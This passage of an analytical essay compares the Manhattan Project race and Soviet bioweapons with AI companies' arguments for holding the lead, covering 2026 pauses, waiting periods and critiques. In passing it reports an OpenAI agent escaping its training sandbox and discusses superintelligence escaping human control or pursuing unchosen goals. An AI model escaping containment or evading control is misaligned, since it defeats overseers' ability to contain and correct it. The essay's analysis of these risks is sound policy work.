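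Compton also said it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. If giving up the bomb had made a Nazi victory certain, a limit of three in a million on that risk would mean he considered the end of humanity about 330,000 times as bad as a Nazi victory.

But giving up the bomb would have removed the danger only if nobody else tested one, so even the decision about ignition depended on what the Germans were doing.

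### The race with Germany

The Allies had good reason to fear a German bomb. Otto Hahn had discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938, and physicists soon realised that it might produce a chain reaction. In March 1939, Leo Szilard, Teller and Fermi met in New York to discuss whether to publish their results. Fermi wanted to publish but accepted the majority's decision not to, which was consistent with Bostrom and colleagues' principle of conformity. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris had not agreed to this and published its results. By the end of April, Germany had a secret nuclear project.

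In 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees working in Birmingham, showed that a bomb made from nearly pure uranium-235 was feasible. Frisch later explained that they pursued the idea because some German scientists had very probably had it too.

*How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) argues that Germany never started a bomb programme. Its scientists studied nuclear energy, but nobody gave the government a realistic account of how a bomb would work, like the one Frisch and Peierls had given the British government. A German army report of February 1942 praised the prospects of a plutonium explosive, but the scientists had done no work on one.

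By then, the war in Russia was going badly, and the army had orders to stop any research that would not produce results in time. It handed the project to a civilian research council. In June 1942, Speer concluded that an atomic bomb was not worth pursuing and backed the V-2 rocket instead. The rocket programme cost about 2 billion marks, while the nuclear project received an estimated 10 million over the whole war. The scientists went on working on reactors but never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

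Historians still disagree about whether the German scientists tried to build a bomb. Mark Walker, who has written several books on the project, thinks they worked as hard as they could with the materials they had. Popp and colleagues disagree, partly because Heisenberg and the physicist Wolfgang Gentner kept the project from using captured particle accelerators that could have helped it study plutonium. Both sides accept that Germany never made the industrial effort a bomb required.

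Ord still considers the threat serious, because Germany started early and spent more on the V-2 than the United States spent on the bomb. Popp and colleagues think Germany might have built a few plutonium bombs by 1944, but only if it had made a determined start by about mid-1940. The fear of a German bomb was therefore more realistic when Frisch and Peierls wrote than when the American project expanded in 1942.

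Some of the evidence was available during the war. German scientists published about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays, many by people a bomb project would have needed. Peierls studied the German journals for the first few years and found no sign of a large project. In March 1944, Oppenheimer saw a newly published German paper that suggested its authors were far behind, but he warned that it might be a deliberate deception. The Allies had reason to be cautious, since underestimating Germany could have left Hitler with the only atomic bomb.

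In November 1944, a US Army unit called Alsos found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was far from building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos before Christmas, for the reason described earlier, but almost everyone else stayed. The Americans tested their first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

By that time, the project had other purposes. In *Leaving the Bomb Project*, Rotblat recalls Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Some officials also hoped it would end the war with Japan. James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

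Rotblat had wanted the bomb only to counter Germany, whereas Groves also wanted the advantage of having it. According to CERN Courier, Compton and Oppenheimer mediated between leaders who wanted the United States and Britain to gain a political advantage as the only countries with the bomb, and scientists who wanted to prevent this.

The race also helped the next rival, the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist with the British team at Los Alamos, gave the Soviets detailed information about the design of the plutonium bomb.

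### Four years of monopoly

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb lasted from the July 1945 test until the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949, but it fell short of exclusive control. American officials discussed a preventive attack to stop the Soviet project, but President Truman never seriously pursued the idea.

The early U.S. stockpile was small. *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile, 1945 to 1950* (Rosenberg, 1982) lists two bombs at the end of 1945, nine in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. None was ready to use, and a team of 39 men needed more than two days to assemble one. By 1949 there were about 200 bombs, according to von Hippel in *American Scientist* (2010).

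The value of the monopoly depended on how long it would last, and most experts expected it to last longer than it did. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, collects their forecasts:

| Forecaster | When | Expected date of a Soviet bomb | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Szilard | October 1945 | 1951 | About 2 years |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 | 11 to 16 years |
| Bethe and Frederick Seitz | 1946 | About 1951 | About 2 years |
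| Compton | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest | About 3 years or more |
| CIA | September 1948 | Probably mid-1953 | About 4 years |

Groves knew more about building a bomb than anyone else in the table, but made the worst forecast. He had secretly gained control of 97% of the world's known uranium and thought that the damaged Soviet economy could not build the necessary factories. Gordin finds that getting uranium and building factories did slow the Soviet project more than the physics did. But Groves had not allowed for Stalin's power to force a whole economy to serve the project, however much the population suffered. He also seems to have ignored Soviet spying, though he knew more about it than the other forecasters.

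A leader who expects a monopoly to last 20 years has less reason to trade it for an agreement than one who expects it to last four. Some people proposed such a trade early. In 1944, Niels Bohr persuaded President Roosevelt that the United States and Britain should tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, but Churchill refused. A month after Hiroshima, Secretary of War Henry Stimson warned Truman that excluding the Soviets would almost certainly cause a desperate secret arms race. Stalin had already made the bomb the Soviet Union's highest priority, saying that Hiroshima had destroyed the balance of power.

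Ord thinks that Bohr's plan would have given away little, since Soviet spies were already learning the secrets. But nobody can tell whether the plan would have prevented the arms race, and Gordin is certain that Republicans in Congress would have punished Truman for sharing the secrets.

In 1946, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. A report by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal recommended an international authority that would own all the world's nuclear material. Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch added penalties that no country could veto, and the United States would keep its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the existing bombs destroyed first. Vyacheslav Molotov, its foreign minister, called the plan a "veiled monopoly for the United States".

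The dispute was partly about who would take the first risk. The American plan required the Soviet Union to open its territory to inspectors and stop its own project while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet plan required the United States to give up its bombs before it could check what the Soviet Union was doing. A better order of steps might have helped if both sides had preferred joint control to an arms race, but no order would have worked if Stalin was determined to have a bomb anyway.

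The American nuclear monopoly did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its hold on Eastern Europe or from challenging the United States in Berlin. In June 1948, Soviet forces blocked the roads, railways and canals into West Berlin. Truman supplied it by air and sent B-29 bombers to Britain. The same type of aircraft had bombed Hiroshima, but these could not carry atomic bombs. Stalin ended the blockade in May 1949 without forcing the Western powers out.

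These events support two interpretations. One is that the monopoly gave the United States little influence, because the Soviet Union started the crisis when it had no bomb and the United States had about 50. The other is that the monopoly limited Soviet actions, because Soviet forces did not shoot down the supply planes or invade Western Europe. Molotov hinted in November 1947 that the atomic secret was no longer a secret, which fits the second interpretation. Gordin says that such hints could deter an American attack, and Soviet leaders would have had little reason to bluff if they thought the monopoly did not matter.

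But the success of the airlift and the toll of another war could also explain Soviet restraint. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan in the same week as the atomic bombings, so that may also have contributed to Japan's surrender. Ord says it is unclear whether Japan would have surrendered after the Soviet invasion without the bombs.

The Soviet test ended any advantage the United States got from being the only country with the bomb. The United States responded by developing the hydrogen bomb, and by the mid-1960s it had more than 30,000 warheads. Even with this much larger arsenal, it was in much greater danger than in 1949.

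### Whether nuclear weapons win concessions

Political scientists who look for patterns across many crises distinguish deterrence from compellence. Deterrence means discouraging an adversary from acting, while compellence means making it give something up or reverse what it has done.

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied 210 demands that states backed with military threats between 1918 and 2001. Nuclear-armed states got what they demanded about 20% of the time, compared with 32% for other states. After allowing for other differences, Sechser and Fuhrmann concluded that nuclear weapons did not make these demands more successful. They argue that the weapons are little use for seizing territory and that using them would seriously harm the attacker's own interests, so threats to use them over ordinary disputes are hard to believe.

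In *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, Matthew Kroenig (2013) studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states and found that a larger arsenal helped. The side with more weapons achieved its main goals in 14 of 26 cases (54%), while the side with fewer did so in 4 of 26 (15%). Kroenig argues that a state that would suffer less in a nuclear war can take more risks in a crisis.

Sechser and Fuhrmann object that Kroenig's 52 observations are 26 pairs of states, each counted twice. With so few cases, a handful of judgments about who won could change the result. If four of the stronger side's wins had gone to the weaker side, the success rates would have been 38% for the stronger side and 31% for the weaker.

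The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Sechser and Fuhrmann compare states with and without nuclear weapons, while Kroenig compares larger and smaller arsenals. Kroenig's data exclude the American nuclear monopoly because every crisis in them involves at least two nuclear-armed states. Sechser and Fuhrmann's comparison is closer to that situation, but it could be misleading if nuclear-armed states make harder demands or if some opponents give in before anyone makes a formal threat.

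Kroenig's explanation also depends on unequal harm. If a disaster such as an ignited atmosphere would hurt both sides equally, the side with more weapons would fear it just as much, so it could not use the danger to pressure the other.

### A secret arsenal under a treaty ban

The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned developing, producing or stockpiling them. The Soviet Union joined the treaty but expanded its programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The treaty did not require regular inspections, so the programme could employ tens of thousands of people while other governments were unable to prove it existed.

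In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), an investigation by Matthew Meselson and colleagues, found that at least 66 people had died. Most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and farm animals had died further along the same line.

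The Soviet Union seems to have gained little, if anything, from its biological weapons. They are not known to have won it any concessions. A government cannot openly threaten to use weapons that it claims not to have, and weapons cannot deter an enemy that doesn't know about them. They might have been useful in a major war, but the Soviet Union already had thousands of nuclear weapons for that.

One motive for the Soviet programme was a mistaken belief that the United States was secretly continuing its own. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, writes in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues believed this. In December 1991, he visited American sites with a Soviet inspection team and saw that the American programme had ended. Like Rotblat, he had been helping his country keep up with a rival that was not developing the weapons. He left Biopreparat soon after the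 visit and moved to the United States.

The 1979 anthrax accident harmed only the people of Sverdlovsk, because anthrax rarely spreads from person to person. But the Soviet programme also worked on smallpox, which spreads easily, and continued this work after other countries had stopped vaccinating against smallpox. An escaped virus could have killed people in every country, including those that had kept their promise to give up biological weapons.

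## AI developers' case for holding the lead themselves

The physicists who joined the atomic bomb project feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Some leaders of today's AI companies make a similar case for their own work. In outline, it has three premises and a conclusion:

- Somebody will build powerful AI whether or not we do.
- We understand its dangers, or manage them, better than our rivals.
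- Being ahead lets us use that knowledge to make everyone safer.
- So we should be ahead.

Amodei made Anthropic's case in November 2026, when he wrote that the risks of AI depend on how people build it and can be very small "with the right choices". He calls the company's strategy a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety methods that other companies can adopt, and tries to show that careful companies attract good staff. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice.

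Amodei denies that this means rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI. His case does not rest on the saviour premium, because making a rival more careful helps even if the rival wins.

He concedes that the strategy also works from behind, though less well, and that a leader speeds up the whole field. This could cancel the benefit. Suppose Anthropic's example helps every developer learn about safety 20% faster. Under Tan's formula for safety research, that gain disappears if Anthropic's presence also shortens the available time by a sixth. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws other companies into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better practices. He also considers even the best current practices inadequate.

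Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, write in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) that competition helps prevent a concentration of power, and that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. Their argument supports being among the leaders, but not giving one company exclusive control.

The national version of the argument is that a democracy should lead. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum collect examples in *Against racing to AGI*. Altman and Amodei have said that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing AGI before authoritarian ones. The US government's AI Action Plan calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race".

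Supporters of this version also fear what an authoritarian government would do with AI that works, so their argument does not require American developers to be more careful than Chinese ones. But it gives no reason to prefer one American company to another.

### Whether somebody else would build it

One company's withdrawal would probably not stop the technology, because another could soon take its place. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

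The technology is less clearly inevitable if all the developers could stop together. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatures suggest that many people at these companies would like the option of joint restraint, though most of them do not decide what their employers do.

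China's intentions are harder to judge. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent certain to race, but think such certainty is implausible.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, proposes that the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as it could without losing. Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development.

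Amodei also wants coordination with China, but he considers a pause "infeasible and undesirable" and writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". They disagree partly about how bad it would be to be wrong about China. If the US lead is six to twelve months, a three-month pause that China ignored would use up a quarter to half of it.

### What outsiders can check

In a reply to StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a commenter called RogerDearnaley puts numbers on the claim that a developer is safer than its rivals. The commenter supposes that developing AI quickly has an 80% chance of going well if Anthropic does it and a 60% chance if a rival does, and concludes that stopping alone would be a bad bet.

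Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that the prize is 10, the disaster cost is 100 and the investment cost is 1. Leading is then worth −13 to Anthropic, and leaving the technology to the rival is worth −40. Leading would still be better if Anthropic's true chance of avoiding disaster were only 56%. So if a rival is certain to build the technology, Anthropic could badly overestimate that chance and still be right to lead.

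The result is more sensitive to how much Anthropic changes everyone's speed. Suppose the rival would otherwise work alone and unhurried, and Anthropic has an even chance of beating it. Under Tan's formula, entering the race stops being worthwhile if it cuts both sides' time for safety research by more than about 30%. All these outcomes are still worse than nobody building the technology.

The gap of 20 percentage points is only an illustration, and outsiders can do little to check such a figure. The best evidence comes from evaluators whom a company lets in, such as METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. METR was able to publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

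Anthropic said it was "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a sensible reason, but the secrecy that protects a lead also hides much of the evidence that the company deserves one. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Anthropic has also begun to publish some figures. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well it oversees the actions of AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk teams. Such figures can show whether Anthropic is becoming more careful, but readers could tell whether it is more careful than OpenAI, Google or a Chinese developer only if those companies published the same figures.

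Accident reports are a poor guide to which company is safer. OpenAI has disclosed that one of its AI agents escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. A company that reports no such escape may be safer, or it may have searched less thoroughly or kept quiet. The unilateralist's curse is another reason to doubt a company's view of its own safety, because the most confident company is the most likely to have overrated itself.

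Some of Anthropic's critics reject its claim. On 18 November 2026, the day before the company went public, they published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control, and concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, report that the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind their newsletter, led the effort and that more than 1,000 people signed within a week.

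The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and Guillaume Verdon, known for wanting faster AI development. They are unlikely to agree on what should happen instead.

Anthropic could be unsafe, as the statement alleges, and still be safer than its rivals. The statement describes the rivals as racing too, and does not claim that any of them is more careful. The accusation is serious if the alternative is that nobody builds self-improving AI. But if a rival is certain to build it, Anthropic only needs to be the better of two bad options for its argument to hold.

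### How long a lead lasts

Amodei estimates that US companies' models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. Other estimates compare the best models that companies keep on their own servers with the best "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. A developer cannot take back an open-weight model once people have copied it.

Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, put the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best public closed models in early December 2026. Epoch AI (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a longer gap in cybersecurity.

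These figures are estimates in months based on test scores, so they depend on which tests are used. Companies also have stronger unreleased models, so comparisons of public models may misjudge the real lead. But none of the estimates suggests that the leader is years ahead.

A discovery in cryptography shows how quickly a second developer can reach a similar ability. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Both had been testing unreleased models "in recent months". They are withholding the methods and exact dates, and do not say whether they found the same weaknesses, so outsiders cannot measure the gap between them. They also warn that "American labs are not the only research labs".

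The discovery also supports the claim that a lead can be useful. The companies told the US government about it, restricted access to the findings and sped up their own systems' move to newer cryptographic standards, which do not share the weaknesses. They had expected the move to take several years and now plan to finish in the first half of 2027.

If open-weight models could find the weaknesses six or seven months after the announcement, the two companies would finish just in time, but organisations on slower schedules would finish too late. This comparison is rough because Epoch's figure covers cybersecurity in general, and open-weight models may take longer to match original work in cryptography.

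The head start helped because the companies could warn others to change their systems without revealing how to attack those systems. Neither company needed exclusive control to give this warning. A warning would do less to protect people from a dangerous AI system that a rival was about to deploy.

Even a short lead would matter a lot if it brought a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think supporters of racing imagine a level of AI that would let whoever reached it defeat anyone with even slightly weaker AI. They suggest the size of the gap may matter more than the level. If AI progressed through numbered levels, a country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29.

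They argue that a large gap may be hard to achieve because each further advance may take more computing power and data than the last, which would make catching up easier than moving ahead. Theft could also close the gap. They put AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where only level 5 would protect against a determined attack by a powerful state.

A rival that expected to lose might also sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres, so a lead that looked decisive could be the most dangerous kind to hold.

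Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could change if AI systems became good at designing better AI systems. Each improvement might then speed up the next, and a lead of a few months could become a large gap. It is uncertain whether returns would diminish in that case too.

Domination would also require overcoming nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even from superintelligence. They add that a state that feared losing its arsenal might still be quicker to use it in a crisis.

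### Whether developers would spend a lead on safety

A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses some of it to slow down. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said that he would support a pause if every other company and country joined it. Amodei said there that he would prefer slower progress, but that America's adversaries were building the same technology at a similar pace. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he said, the pace would be a question between him and Hassabis, and he was confident they could settle it.

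Both men offered restraint on conditions that others would have to meet. The following month, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, which the organisers of the MisAnthropic Statement held against it (Constantin, 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*).

In November, though, Anthropic did slow part of its work alone. Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted to protect the model better from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as its developers intend. He wrote that no accident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Six weeks is a large part of a lead that is rarely more than a few months.

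One reader of the announcement wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of training and would have spent those weeks on the next stage anyway. Another replied that employees would probably expose a false claim. RogerDearnaley pointed out that the company was also moving many researchers from capabilities work to safety work.

The delay may have had little effect on how soon dangerous AI arrives. Lifland reports a median estimate of two to three days from the AI Futures Project's model, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because the rest of Anthropic's research continues during the delay. The estimate excludes the benefit of better security.

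Anthropic also announced an experiment in which it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The purpose is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how much a waiting period would delay superintelligence. They estimated that a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days, because researchers could keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk.

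Tan's formula gives a rough idea of what these periods might be worth. Suppose that a team learns at a rate of 0.5 per year and would otherwise have three years for safety research:

| Extra time for safety research | What would provide it | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22.3% |
| 2 to 3 days | Anthropic's six-week delay | 22.2% |
| 37 days | A 14-day wait for each new model | 21.2% |
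| 126 days | A 60-day wait for each new model | 18.8% |
| 1 year | The shorter period Amodei hopes for | 13.5% |
| 2 years | The longer period | 8.2% |

A country that used its whole lead of six to twelve months would lower the risk to between 17.4% and 13.5%. It could not gain two years without an agreement or some way of slowing its rivals. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, so it would probably require an agreement with China.

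In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the 14-day wait is like slowing to about 85 km/h, whereas the driver should stop.

OpenAI also says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after the agent's escape, "at a real competitive cost". On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. They argued that shared rules would keep careful companies from falling behind. They also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than have humans lose control of the future.

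Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respected it, or what would happen to companies that didn't. OpenAI suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied four days later. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), he offers to collaborate and publishes Anthropic's own scores, data that companies rarely share. But he argues that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. The perplexity score describes a model after pretraining, before the company teaches it to solve problems by rewarding good answers. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its model more capable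 in the later stage.

This is a practical problem rather than a refusal. An agreement based on a poor measure would allow hidden progress, which undermines restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's models. But if each company would hold back as long as the other did, they are in something like a stag hunt, and they need a way to verify each other's restraint more than they need a lead.

### Whether the winner would control the result

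The case for leading also depends on the leader being able to control what it builds. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares dispute that it could in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that developers train an AI system until it behaves well rather than writing its goals, and cannot tell what goals it will pursue once it is far more capable than people. They conclude that a superintelligence built this way would probably pursue goals that nobody chose, and that people would not survive. On this view, the outcome is the same whether a careful company, a reckless one, a democracy or a dictatorship builds it first.

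In the terms of the earlier examples, Yudkowsky and Soares think the safety probability is close to zero for everyone. If it is 5% for both an actor and its rival, leading is worth −95.5 and following is worth −95. The actor should then not lead even if the rival is certain to go ahead, because the small chance of winning the prize is worth less than the investment.

A developer might reply that even a small advantage in safety is worth having. If its own chance of a safe outcome were 6%, leading would be worth −94.4, slightly better than following. But any such advantage is tiny compared with the roughly 95 that each side would gain if both stopped. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want an international ban on building superintelligence, rather than a race won by a more careful developer.

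Amodei says developers can change the odds of a good outcome by how they train, examine and test their models, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this rather than arguing for it. Evidence from current models cannot settle the question, because a method that works on them may fail on more capable ones.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes control less likely, though they do not assume that control is impossible. They reason that much safety research is useful only to a developer that can hold back. A test that shows a model to be dangerous does little good if the company cannot risk delaying the model. Racing also leaves less time to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

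They add that even if a company solved the technical problem of control, obedient AI could still cause a catastrophe. A small group might use it to seize power, or a rival might start a war to prevent that. People might also hand over more and more decisions to AI because their competitors had done so, until nobody could take them back. Being first might make the first two dangers worse.

Amodei thinks developers should slow down without stopping. He wants laws requiring outside testing, evaluators inside each company and limits on how quickly AI can improve itself. He writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

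That promise fits the calculation above, because an actor gains nothing by leading if the technology will almost certainly fail in anyone's hands. But now that Anthropic has dropped its commitments to pause unilaterally, whether it keeps the promise depends on what its leaders believe at the time. They would be judging a technology on which investors had just staked more than $81 billion.
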